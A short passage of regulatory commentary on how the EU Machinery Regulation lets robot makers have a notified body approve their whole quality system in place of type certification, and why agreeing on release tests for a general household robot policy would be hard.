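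The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of Article 43, and the Omnibus doesn't expressly require the Commission to add one. As a partial substitute, the Regulation lets a maker choose to have a notified body approve its whole quality system, including how it designs and tests its robots, instead of certifying one type. The maker must then report intended changes to that system and accept audits and unannounced visits. This could suit a company that releases updates often, provided the notified body looks closely at the release tests. For a general household policy, the hard part would be agreeing on those tests, because no fixed set covers everything a family might ask for.
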